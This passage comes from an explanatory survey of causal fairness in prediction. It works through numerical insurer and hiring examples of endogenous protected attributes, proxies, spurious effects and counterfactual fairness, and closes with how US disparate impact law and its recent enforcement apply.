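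The choice of definition for A can sometimes avoid the selection problem. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) studies prosecutors who decide whether to charge people after reading the arresting officer's report. If A is race as the *officer* perceives it, the arrest is an effect of A. If A is race as the *prosecutor* perceives it, the arrest comes before A and cannot be its effect. The paper shows that arrest records can then reveal discrimination in charging even if the arrests were discriminatory.

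The method assumes that, among arrested people with the same recorded features, perceived race is unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make under each perception. This assumption fails if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher lacks and such statements are more common in one group's cases. The result also covers only the charging decision, so it cannot rule out discrimination by the police.

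### Whether anyone can intervene on race or sex

The procedure assumes that do(A = a) makes sense for the attribute. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, recount that the statistician Paul Holland denied that race should count as a cause, under the slogan "no causation without manipulation". But the physical impossibility of manipulating something is, on its own, a weak reason to deny that it is a cause. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites Pearl's example of the moon, which causes the tides through its gravity although nobody can move it.

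A more serious objection concerns what race and sex are. Traag and Waltman ask whether a man's clothes and hairstyle should also change when we imagine how an employer would have treated him had he been a woman. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that such counterfactuals reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a widely held alternative, on which race and gender are social constructions. On this view, race and gender help sustain norms about people's appearance, wealth, education and criminal history, and those norms in turn influence race and gender.

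This threatens modularity, the assumption that we can replace the equation for one variable and leave the others alone. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu challenge modularity for social groups such as gender. Suppose that being a woman in some society partly *consists in* facing certain expectations about childcare. Then a graph with an arrow from gender to those expectations treats part of the category as its effect. We cannot change gender first and let the expectations respond, because changing gender already involves changing them. Asking whether gender is endogenous would be equally confused, at least with respect to those expectations. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, therefore require an analyst to specify what a social category is before supposing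 it different.

Traag and Waltman agree that the difficulty is real but deny that it is limited to people. It is just as unclear how to make a scientific paper more interdisciplinary without changing its topic or style. They have no definitive solution, but do not think this is a reason to stop studying bias.

One way around the objection is to intervene on perception. An experimenter can change the race stated in an incident report and see whether prosecutors decide differently. This intervention is clear but narrow. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that changing the origin stated on a CV misses the other consequences that a different true origin would have had, such as its effects on the applicant's schooling. It adds that modelling how people perceive a category still requires understanding what the category means socially. Perceived race is also likely to be endogenous, because a name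 or address in the file can influence both the perception and the decision.

In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) ask instead how much of a racial inequality would remain if the groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status early in life. Suppose the rate of some disease differs by 10 percentage points between two groups, but by only 6 points among people with the same childhood status. Under suitable assumptions, equalising childhood status would leave a gap of 6 points. This hypothetical intervention is on childhood status, so it doesn't require imagining a change in race. An analyst who took childhood status to be the only common cause of race and the disease could read the same 6 points as the total effect of race. VanderWeele and Robinson avoid that contested claim by interpreting the 6 points as the inequality that would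 remain, rather than as a response to do(A = a).

Others keep the intervention on race but interpret it differently. Kusner and colleagues regard it as shorthand for several more specific interventions, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could carry out all of them together. In an earlier working paper, VanderWeele and Robinson consider a similar reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. Plečko and Bareinboim treat do(A = a) as a formal operation on a model, whether or not anybody could perform the intervention in practice.

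The formal definition meets Holland's objection but not that of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that we *can* replace one equation and leave the rest intact. How much their objection matters depends on the prediction. The formula for R is software and stays the same however a person came to have A, so the dispute concerns only the links between A and the formula's inputs. If an input is neither part of the attribute nor an effect of it, as with traffic tickets when the attribute is religion in the insurer's graph, the objection gives no reason to doubt that the total effect is zero.

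## What goes wrong when the attribute is endogenous

Zero total effect guarantees equal predictions across groups when the attribute is a root and the sample is unselected, but not when the attribute is endogenous. A numerical version of the insurer's case shows how large the remaining difference can be.

### A gap remains

Suppose half of all drivers are cautious (C = 1). Of these, 80 percent follow a certain religion (A = 1), compared with 20 percent of other drivers. Whatever their religion, 10 percent of cautious drivers and 50 percent of the others have a ticket, and the insurer charges everyone with a ticket a high premium (R = 1). For 1,000 drivers this gives:

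| | Followers | Non-followers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 400 | 100 |
| Other drivers | 100 | 400 |
| Cautious drivers with a ticket | 40 | 10 |
| Other drivers with a ticket | 50 | 200 |
| Drivers who pay the high premium | 90 of 500 (18%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Among followers, 18 percent pay the high premium, compared with 42 percent of non-followers, an observed gap of −24 percentage points. Yet if we made all 1,000 drivers follow the religion, 500 of them would still be cautious. Of those 500, 50 would have tickets, as would 250 of the others, so 300 drivers, or 30 percent, would pay the high premium. The same 300 would pay if we made none of them follow it, so the total effect is zero.

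The gap exists because most followers are cautious and most non-followers are not. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) describes the same possibility in schools. If ADHD diagnosis rates vary with family socioeconomic status, and that status also affects science and mathematics results, pupils with and without a diagnosis will have different results even if they are treated identically.

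### Splitting the gap

To separate the two sources of a gap, Plečko and Bareinboim compare setting a value of A with observing it. They call the difference the experimental spurious effect, or Exp-SE:

Exp-SE(a) = P(R = 1 | do(A = a)) − P(R = 1 | A = a)

The two terms can differ only if the people who already have the value a are unlike the rest of the population in some other way. For the insurer:

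Exp-SE(0) = 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12  
Exp-SE(1) = 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12

Rearranging the definition gives P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | do(A = a)) − Exp-SE(a). If we write this out for both values and subtract, we get:

P(R = 1 | A = 1) − P(R = 1 | A = 0)  
= [P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)) − Exp-SE(1)] − [P(R = 1 | do(A = 0)) − Exp-SE(0)]  
= TE + Exp-SE(0) − Exp-SE(1)

With the insurer's numbers:

−0.24 = 0 + (−0.12 − 0.12)

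The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any causal graph. We need the graph to work out the do terms. If A is a root and the sample is unselected, both experimental spurious effects are zero and the gap equals the total effect.

The two parts can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose the insurer is prejudiced and charges the high premium to a random 20 percent of the followers who have no ticket. Now 34.4 percent of followers pay it, which is still below the 42 percent of non-followers. But if we set everyone's religion, 44 percent would pay as followers and only 30 percent as non-followers:

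−0.076 = 0.14 + (−0.12 − 0.096)

An auditor who compared only the two groups' premiums would conclude that the insurer favours the followers, when in fact it discriminates against them.

There are often several common causes, such as personality and region, and an analyst may want to know how much each contributes. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that researchers have many tools for decomposing causal effects but almost none for decomposing spurious dependence. It proves that one can also decompose the experimental spurious effect, at least in models without hidden common causes.

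### Why parity and separation misjudge the insurer

The insurer's prediction fails both demographic parity and separation, which is why Baer and colleagues prefer a causal criterion here. The 24-point gap shows that it fails parity. It fails separation even though separation compares only drivers with the same outcome, which might seem to account for followers actually having fewer accidents.

It does not. Suppose 10 percent of cautious drivers and 30 percent of the others go on to have an accident, and that tickets make no further difference among people with the same personality. The shares who paid the high premium are then:

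| | Followers | Non-followers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who have an accident | 19 of 70 (27%) | 61 of 130 (47%) |
| Drivers who do not | 71 of 430 (17%) | 149 of 370 (40%) |

An accident is weak evidence about personality, because cautious people have accidents too. Of the 70 followers who have an accident, 40 are cautious, compared with 10 of the 130 non-followers who have one. Cautious people rarely have tickets, so even among drivers with accidents, followers have fewer tickets and pay less.

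The insurer could achieve parity by charging the high premium to 60 followers without tickets and excusing 60 non-followers with tickets. Then 30 percent of each group would pay it. But two customers with the same driving record could now pay different amounts because of their religion. If the insurer picked the 60 people in each group at random, achieving parity would create a total effect of 19 percentage points, because about 40 percent of all drivers would pay the high premium if we set them to be followers and about 21 percent if we set them to be non-followers.

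Could a cleverer rule satisfy both criteria? Let b₁ be the chance that a follower without a ticket pays the high premium, and let d₁ be the amount by which a ticket raises that chance. Let b₀ and d₀ be the same quantities for non-followers. The two criteria then require:

Parity: b₁ + 0.18d₁ = b₀ + 0.42d₀  
Zero total effect: b₁ + 0.30d₁ = b₀ + 0.30d₀

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives d₁ = −d₀. A ticket would have to raise the premium for one religion and lower it by the same amount for the other. No insurer would want such a rule, so an insurer that uses tickets sensibly has to choose between the criteria.

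Parity gives the wrong result in this case only if the aim is to stop religion from influencing premiums. If the aim is for members of different religions to pay the same on average, parity gives the right result and zero total effect does not. Whether the remaining gap is unfair is a separate question.

### A dispute over religion and hiring

Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit with the same structure and a much larger gap. A company hires every applicant with a high level of education and nobody else. In this society, education makes people less religious, and religious belief influences where people live. With A for religious belief, C for education and M for the applicant's location, the graph is:

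A ← C → R  
A → M

A rejected applicant sues for religious discrimination. The court obtains the company's past decisions and finds a large difference between believers and non-believers, which the company attributes to education. An expert witness applies six well-known causal measures to the records, including the total effect, and is confused when none of them detects anything.

In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, Zhang and Bareinboim estimated an observed gap of −1, which means that the company hired every non-believer and no believers. The estimated total effect was −0.014. Their own measure of spurious dependence was −1, so it accounted for the entire gap. (Their description of the lawsuit gives the gap as 1, but they define it as the believers' rate minus the non-believers' rate, so −1 is the correct sign.)

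Their measure is not the same as Exp-SE. It compares the two actual groups under one setting of the attribute:

P(R(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(R = 1 | A = 0)

The first term is the rate at which the company would have hired the believers had they been non-believers. They would still have had little education, so the rate is 0. The second term is the actual rate for non-believers, which is 1. The experimental spurious effects in this case are −0.5 for non-believers and 0.5 for believers, so they also account for the whole gap.

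The paper then classifies measures by the kinds of dependence they can detect:

| Measure | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Backdoor dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect within a group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural indirect effect | No | Yes | No |
| Natural direct effect | Yes | No | No |
| Controlled direct effect | Yes | No | No |
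| Quantitative input influence | Yes | No | No |
| Their counterfactual direct effect | Yes | No | No |
| Their counterfactual indirect effect | No | Yes | No |
| Their counterfactual spurious effect | No | No | Yes |

The natural direct effect is the change in R when we change A in the formula for R but keep the mediators at the values they would have had without the change. The natural indirect effect is the change in R when we change only the mediators. Quantitative input influence is the change in the average prediction when we draw A at random, independently of the other inputs. Zhang and Bareinboim's counterfactual direct and indirect effects are the two natural effects among people who actually have a given value of A.

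A "yes" in the table means that this kind of dependence can, but need not, make the measure differ from zero. The observed gap has three yeses, yet it was almost zero in their other simulation, where the two large effects cancelled.

One result for the lawsuit is puzzling. Zhang and Bareinboim describe all six standard measures as statistically zero, but report a quantitative input influence of −0.33. Chance alone would rarely move an average of 5,000 yes-or-no decisions by more than 2 percentage points, so −0.33 is a large deviation from zero.

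The extreme gap also makes it impossible to determine the total effect from the records. In the simulation, every applicant with a high level of education is a non-believer and every applicant with a low level is a believer. With no educated believers in the records, we cannot tell whether the company would have hired one. A company that ignored education and hired every non-believer and no believers would have produced the same religions, education levels and decisions, but its total effect would be −1 instead of 0.

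The finding of no total effect therefore depends on knowing how the company decides, which is what the lawsuit is about. To learn this from records alone, the court would need overlap, meaning both believers and non-believers at each level of education. The insurer's data have overlap because they include 100 cautious non-followers and 100 incautious followers.

### Proxies pass

Tickets are informative about how people drive, but zero total effect would allow the insurer to use them just as freely if they were informative only about religion. A feature is a proxy if its predictive value comes partly or wholly from what it reveals about A, and an endogenous attribute can have proxies that it does not influence.

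To see this, keep the same 1,000 drivers but suppose that caution has no effect on accidents and religion does. Thirty percent of followers and 10 percent of non-followers have accidents, perhaps because followers drive long distances at night to attend services. The graph is now:

C → A → Y  
C → R

The insurer doesn't ask about religion, but it measures caution with a questionnaire and charges each customer in proportion to the accident rate among people with the same answer:

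Cautious drivers: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26  
Other drivers: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14

Cautious drivers pay almost twice as much as others, although caution causes no accidents. It predicts them only because a cautious driver probably follows the religion. Whether or not they are cautious, 30 percent of followers and 10 percent of non-followers have accidents.

The average price is 0.236 for followers and 0.164 for non-followers, a gap of 0.072. The total effect is still zero. Changing a customer's religion would not change their caution, so it would not change their price, and the average price would be 0.20 whichever religion we assigned to everyone. Counterfactual fairness does not rule out the gap either, because no individual's price would change.

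An insurer that priced openly by religion would charge 0.30 and 0.10, a gap of 0.20, so the questionnaire reproduces 36 percent of that gap. A better proxy would reproduce more. If 99 percent of cautious drivers and 1 percent of the others followed the religion, the prices would be 0.298 and 0.102, and the average prices for the two religions would differ by 0.192. That is 96 percent of the gap under open pricing, and the total effect would still be zero.

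Realistic cases can have this structure. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a health insurer that uses membership of a patient support group to predict who carries the mutation for Huntington's disease. In the paper's graph, carrying the mutation leads people to join. But somebody might also join because a parent has the disease, and each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting the mutation. If everyone joined for that reason, the mutation would have no effect on membership or, therefore, on the price. The insurer would still charge members more, and only because they are more likely to carry the mutation.

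Another case is Ceragioli and Primiero's marital status example. Women are more likely to be widowed, so a lender could use gender purely as a clue to who is widowed. Changing someone's marital status would not change their gender, so the lender would pass a test for the total effect of marital status, though a separate test for gender would detect this use of gender.

### Two kinds of useful information

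Whether caution counts as a proxy depends on the definition. Kilbertus and colleagues use a definition that excludes it, because religion does not influence caution here. Weerts and colleagues contrast this with a statistical definition, under which a variable can be a proxy because it shares a cause with the attribute.

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whom Weerts and colleagues discuss, look instead at why the feature predicts the outcome. They count it as proxy discrimination when the feature is useful because of a causal link between the protected attribute and the outcome. For instance, part-time work might predict fewer insurance claims only because women are more likely to work part-time and also drive more safely.

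Weerts and colleagues give a contrasting example of a hiring algorithm that judges applicants by their vocabulary. Suppose education improves vocabulary and qualifications and makes people less religious. Religious applicants would then get lower scores, but vocabulary would predict qualifications because education improves both, not because vocabulary reveals religion. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination. It may still be indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

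The tickets in the first insurance case resemble vocabulary, while the questionnaire in the second case resembles part-time work. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks the various definitions into elements that help to locate the difference:

| Element | Tickets, when caution prevents accidents | Questionnaire, when only religion affects accidents |
|---|---|---|
| The feature helps to reveal religion | Yes | Yes |
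| The formula uses the feature | Yes | Yes |
| The formula does not use religion itself | Yes | Yes |
| Premiums differ by religion | Yes | Yes |
| The formula uses the feature because it reveals religion | No | Yes |
| The insurer would drop the feature if it could use religion | No | Yes |

The last two elements depend on what causes accidents, but zero total effect restricts only the prediction R, so it cannot distinguish between the two cases. In both, personality influences religion and premiums, and religion does not influence premiums.

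Baer and colleagues object to this kind of proxy elsewhere in the same paper. In their loan example, race influences hair colour, which has no effect on repayment. They write that a lender that uses hair colour is merely using "a noisy version of A". The questionnaire is also a noisy version of A. But race is a root in the loan example, so zero total effect would rule out a loan decision based on hair colour alone if race changes the probability of approval.

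In general, if A is a root and the sample is unselected, a prediction that uses a proxy for A cannot pass the criterion unless something cancels the proxy's effect. A proxy must be statistically dependent on A. Because no arrow leads into A and no selection opens a path through a collider, this dependence can arise only if A influences the proxy. A formula that uses the proxy then passes that influence on to the prediction. Another part of the formula could cancel it, but this would also remove any gap between the groups, because the total effect of a root attribute equals the observed gap.

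Reversing one arrow in the questionnaire example shows the difference. Suppose the religion itself makes people cautious, so that 80 percent of followers become cautious and only 20 percent of non-followers do:

C ← A → Y  
C → R

The insurer's records and prices would be the same. But if we made everyone follow the religion, 80 percent of drivers would become cautious and the average price would be 0.236. If we made nobody follow it, the average would be 0.164. The total effect is now 0.072, so the price list fails the test it passed before. The insurer cannot tell from records of caution, religion and accidents whether religion causes caution or caution causes religion, so the verdict depends on outside knowledge about why cautious people tend to be religious. An insurer that wants to exclude proxies in both cases needs a separate rule against them.

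### Opposite effects within the actual groups

Opposite effects on different people can cancel in the total effect even when A is a root, as in the surcharge example with city and country customers. When A is endogenous, effects can also cancel between the groups defined by A, because the attribute can raise predictions for people with one value of A and lower them for people with another.

The effect within group g is the average effect of changing A among people who in fact have A = g:

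P(R(1) = 1 | A = g) − P(R(0) = 1 | A = g)

The total effect is the average of the effects within each group, weighted by group size. If A is a root in an unselected population, the groups differ systematically only in what A influences, so the effect within each group equals the total effect. If A is endogenous, the groups can contain different mixes of people, so the effects can differ between groups.

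Plečko and Bareinboim invent a start-up that hires by gender, age and education. A is 1 for men and 0 for women, C is 1 for older applicants and 0 for younger ones, and M is 1 for applicants with a PhD. Thirty percent of applicants have a PhD, regardless of their gender. The chance of being hired is:

P(R = 1) = (A + C − 2AC) / 5 + M / 6

Young men and older women each get a bonus of 20 percentage points, while young women and older men get none. Being a man instead of a woman therefore changes an applicant's chances by 0.2 × (1 − 2C), which is 0.2 for the young and −0.2 for the old. Half of all applicants are older, so the total effect is:

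0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0

In this model, gender and age share a hidden cause U, which follows a standard normal distribution. For a given U, an applicant has probability s = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)) of being a man, and independently the same probability of being older. High values of U make both more likely, so male applicants tend to be older than female ones. The share of women who are older is:

P(C = 1 | A = 0) = E[s(1 − s)] / E[1 − s] ≈ 0.207 / 0.5 ≈ 0.413

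By symmetry, the share of men who are older is about 0.587. The effect within each group is then:

Women: 0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.413) ≈ 0.035  
Men: 0.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.587) ≈ −0.035

Plečko and Bareinboim report 0.036 for women and do not give the figure for men. They compute the women's figure as a direct effect, but gender does not influence education in this example, so the direct and total effects are equal.

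The signs mean that each group would do better with the other group's gender:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are older | 41% | 59% |
| Share hired now | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Share hired if their gender were different | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Most of the women who apply are young and most of the men are older, and the company prefers men among young applicants and women among older ones. The company hires both groups at the same rate, so it satisfies demographic parity as well as zero total effect, even though their gender lowers the average chances of both the women and the men who apply.

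We can also split the observed gap using the effect among women. The remainder compares men with women as if the women had been men:

0 = 0.035 + (0.133 − 0.167)

Gender costs the women about 3.5 percentage points, and the men's age costs them the same amount by comparison. The split based on Exp-SE hides this. If we set everyone's gender, the company would hire 15 percent of applicants either way, so the experimental spurious effect is about 0.017 for both genders and the two cancel:

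0 = 0 + (0.017 − 0.017)

With groups of unequal size, the harm to a minority can be much larger. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population and its members' attribute lowers their chances by 9 percentage points. The total effect is still zero if the same attribute would raise the chances of people in the majority by 1 point. An analyst concerned about how a decision affects the minority should therefore calculate the effect within that group as well as the total effect.

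Even the effect within a group is an average. Among young applicants, women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to be hired, far more than the 3.5-point effect for women as a whole. Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if the first can be zero only when the second is also zero. In this sense, the effects within groups are more powerful than the total effect, and in the standard fairness model, effects at each level of the common causes are even more powerful. If half of the women and half of the men were older, the effect within each gender would be zero, and only comparing applicants of the same age would show how the company treats them.

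## Whether differences through backdoor paths count as unfair

The insurer's premiums differ by religion even though religion does not affect them. Whether that difference is unfair is a moral question, and researchers who agree on the causal graph can still disagree about it.

### The case for permitting the difference

Baer and colleagues permit this difference because religion influences neither tickets nor personality, and they do not require the insurer to justify using tickets. In their college example, where race influences test scores, the admissions committee must first decide that it accepts this influence.

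Binkyte and colleagues state the principle more generally. In their hiring example, wealth makes candidates both more conservative and more employable. They write that the resulting correlation between politics and hiring "should not count as discrimination".

People who complain of discrimination usually mean that they were treated worse *because of* an attribute. A non-follower with a ticket would still have paid the high premium if they had been a follower, so their religion did not raise their premium. Closing the gap between the two groups, however, would mean charging people by religion.

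People who take this view can still care about the gap and address it in other ways. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out that causal graphs can also help to design interventions before anyone makes a decision. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) separates predictions from decisions. A university could predict each applicant's grades with a fair formula and then reserve a minimum number of places for applicants from a certain background.

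How Binkyte and colleagues treat mediators shows the weakness of the principle. They divide mediators into explaining variables, which an employer can justify using, and proxies, which an employer cannot. If political belief influences both community service and home address, an employer may consider the community service but not the address. If instead wealth determines the address and political belief does not, the address lies on a backdoor path. They exempt such paths without asking for a justification, even though the employer still has no good reason to use the address.

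Baer and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints should depend on the scenario. Their argument is persuasive for careful driving, but it does not follow that every common cause should be treated the same way.

### The case for counting it

Zhang and Bareinboim call dependence through backdoor paths "spurious discrimination" and list it alongside direct and indirect causal discrimination. They think a fairness analysis should explain how outcomes vary with the attribute as it occurs in society, not only what would happen if someone set its value. They point to redlining, in which banks or insurers deny services to residents of certain areas. The areas differ in racial composition, so the refusals affect some races more than others.

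Whether redlining works through a backdoor path depends on the graph. If segregation means that a person's race influences where they can live, the neighbourhood is a mediator:

A → neighbourhood → R

The total effect of race then includes the refusals. But consider applicants who still live where they were born. The same family history may have determined both their race and their address:

A ← family history → neighbourhood → R

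In this second graph, changing an applicant's race would not change their address, so a bank that refused every applicant from the district would satisfy zero total effect, even though the residents would have the same grievance under either graph.

Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar graph for hiring. A complex historical process shapes both a person's race and their socioeconomic status at birth, and both affect whether an employer hires them. They note that causal definitions of fairness permit differences that arise through the backdoor path through socioeconomic status, whereas definitions of health disparities include them. This makes sense if the definitions serve different purposes. People measuring a health disparity want to know how much worse off a group is, so they count the harm from childhood poverty whether or not race caused the poverty, while people asking whether a hospital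 discriminates want to know what the hospital did.

The phrase "spurious discrimination" is too broad to settle whether a difference is unfair, however, because it also covers the insurer's use of tickets. Even in Zhang and Bareinboim's lawsuit example, where a company hires only educated applicants and therefore no believers, education is a legitimate criterion. The phrase describes where a gap comes from, but someone still has to judge whether the reason for the gap is good enough.

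If the reason is not good enough, a decision-maker may want to compensate the disadvantaged group. US law has required affirmative action to be "narrowly tailored", and Zhang and Bareinboim propose a mathematical version of this requirement. Suppose backdoor and indirect paths make believers 20 percentage points less likely to be hired. A preference that raises believers' chance of being hired by up to 20 points would count as narrowly tailored, while a larger one would put non-believers at a disadvantage.

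Such a preference gives religion a direct effect on hiring, so it violates zero total effect unless another effect of religion offsets it. An organisation that adopts the criterion therefore cannot use the preference to close the backdoor gap, but it can still drop the requirement that produces the gap or help people meet it.

### Business necessity, path by path

A third position leaves the choice to business necessity, the justification that permits a feature or path to influence decisions although it produces a group difference. In Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, the designer of a prediction decides separately whether the direct, indirect and backdoor paths qualify:

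- A path that does not qualify must contribute nothing to the gap in R.
- A path that qualifies must contribute as much to the gap in R as it does to the gap in the true outcome Y.

The result is demographic parity if no path qualifies and predictive parity if every path does. Predictive parity requires that people with the same prediction have the same distribution of outcomes, whatever their group.

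The condition on qualifying paths permits less than Baer and colleagues do. In the insurer's example, 14 percent of followers and 26 percent of non-followers have accidents, and the whole difference comes from caution. If the insurer could observe caution and predicted each driver's risk from it, the average predictions would also be 14 and 26 percent, as the condition requires. If the insurer used only tickets, it would predict a risk of about 27 percent for drivers with a ticket and 17 percent for the rest, so the average prediction would be 18.9 percent for followers and 21.1 percent for non-followers. Premiums proportional to these predictions would overcharge followers, because tickets are a poor measure of caution.

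The insurer could correct the averages by also using religion as a proxy for caution. But religion would then have a direct effect of about 10 percentage points on the prediction, even though religion has no effect on accidents. That violates both zero total effect and Plečko and Bareinboim's condition. The insurer would do better to measure caution more accurately.

Judging whole paths is a problem when a single decision about "the backdoor path" covers several common causes. For example, religion and loan defaults could be connected through both temperament and the region where people grew up. A lender might have good reason to consider temperament but not region, so each common cause needs its own decision.

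Another problem is deciding what counts as necessary. Plečko and Bareinboim say that social consensus and legal requirements usually settle this. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes business necessity as relevance to the business or, more broadly, to the decision-maker's utility. The broader reading allows too much, because it would cover even the earlier questionnaire about caution, which improves the insurer's predictions only by revealing who follows the religion. A definition of necessity can exclude such cases only if it requires a feature to be relevant in some other way.

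### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Counterfactual fairness requires that each individual's prediction would have had the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this amounts to demographic parity, and they offer proofs that each criterion implies the other. If it did, counterfactual fairness would already forbid gaps through backdoor paths.

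To show that counterfactual fairness implies parity, they first average its definition over the features within each group g, as in the earlier proof about zero total effect. They then assume that the background variables behind the prediction are independent of the protected attribute, which allows them to drop the group from the condition:

P(R(a) = r | A = g) = P(R(a) = r)

With this step, every group has the same distribution of predictions.

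The proof can fail when the background variable is not independent of the protected attribute. In the insurer's case, the background variable is caution, which is not independent of religion, so followers pay the high premium less often than drivers as a whole even though the premiums are counterfactually fair.

One of Rosenblatt and Witter's two reasons for assuming independence is that no causal model they know of has an arrow into A. That is true of the examples in the literature, but it does not show that real attributes have no causes.

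Their other reason is moral. They regard background variables as features that are within a person's control and fair to use. If these depended on race or gender, they argue, a person's inherent worthiness would too. Independence is a reasonable assumption for race and innate ability, but it is less convincing for religion and caution, because cautious people may be more likely to join a religion without the religion making anyone worthier.

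Silva, a coauthor of *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies that the original paper already let a prediction use causes of the protected attribute. After a discussion with reviewers, the paper included a remark about protecting those causes as well. Silva concedes that the remark was confusingly worded, but says that protecting them was never a requirement. The modeller makes a value judgement about what to protect and may revise it after seeing the graph.

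This reply suggests a way to translate between the two sides. Suppose C is the only common cause of A and R, nothing in the graph causes C, and the sample is unselected. If we protect A alone, the prediction may depend on C. If we protect both and require that setting them together has no effect on R, then

P(R = r | A = a, C = c) = P(R = r | do(A = a, C = c)) = P(R = r)

The first equality holds because no backdoor path leads into the pair (A, C) from outside. R is then independent of A and C jointly, and therefore of A alone, which is demographic parity. For the insurer, this would mean treating caution as a protected attribute and no longer using tickets, unless something else cancelled the tickets' dependence on caution. For redlining, it would mean treating family history as protected, which seems much more reasonable.

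So Rosenblatt and Witter are right about this half of the equivalence when the protected attribute is a root node and the population is unselected, but not when the attribute is endogenous.

The dispute over the other half is whether parity implies counterfactual fairness, and endogeneity does not explain it. Rosenblatt and Witter take any prediction that satisfies parity and declare it a background variable. Changing A then leaves the prediction unchanged by stipulation, so it is counterfactually fair. Silva objects that calling the prediction a background variable does not make it one. Whether A influences the prediction depends on the world, not on what the analyst declares.

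In Silva's counterexample, the protected attribute is a root of the causal graph. Suppose test scores average 60 in group 0 and 70 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The prediction is how many standard deviations a person's score is above their group's average. If scores are normally distributed within each group, the prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds.

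Someone in group 0 who scored 80 gets a prediction of 2. Had they been in group 1, their prediction would have been 2ρ on average, where ρ is the correlation between the scores that the same people would get in the two groups. If ρ = 0.5, that average is 1 instead of 2, so the prediction is not counterfactually fair. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

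Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified. Their theorem covers the case where the analyst may build any model, so it shows only that *some* model makes the prediction fair. In the real world, a person could still have received a different prediction if their protected attribute had been different.

### United States law

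US law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim associate it with a direct effect of A, but intent also matters, and the graph alone does not show intent. An employer who chooses a neutral-looking requirement in order to exclude a group also commits disparate treatment.

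Disparate impact does not require intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Since 1991 it has explicitly prohibited employment practices that cause a disparate impact unless the employer shows that the practices are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose by refusing to adopt a suitable alternative with less impact.

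The statute's test is whether the *practice* causes the disparity, not whether the *attribute* does. If fewer believers than non-believers are educated, a company that hires only educated people causes a hiring gap between the two groups, whatever the reason for the difference in education. *Mind the Gap* notes that the doctrine may prohibit direct, indirect or spurious differences. The Supreme Court had developed the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a power company that required a high-school diploma or passing test scores. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance.

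Applied to the hiring case, where education influences religion but religion does not influence education, the tests can disagree:

| Company's rule | Zero total effect | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact under Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a degree that the job needs | Satisfied | No | Lawful, unless the company refuses a suitable alternative with less impact |
| Require a degree that the job does not need | Satisfied | No, unless the aim is to exclude believers | Unlawful |
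| Add points for believers to close the gap | Violated | Yes | No gap remains |

Federal enforcement of disparate impact rules has shrunk since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact as far as possible. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that in July the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the Department of Health and Human Services.

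Financial and consumer regulators have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and others (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The bureau has also withdrawn advice to lenders on special credit programmes for underserved communities (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

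The effect of these changes varies by area. An agency cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers over disparate impact. But Title VI covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes such as schools and hospitals, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under it, so little of the doctrine remains there once a department rescinds its regulation.

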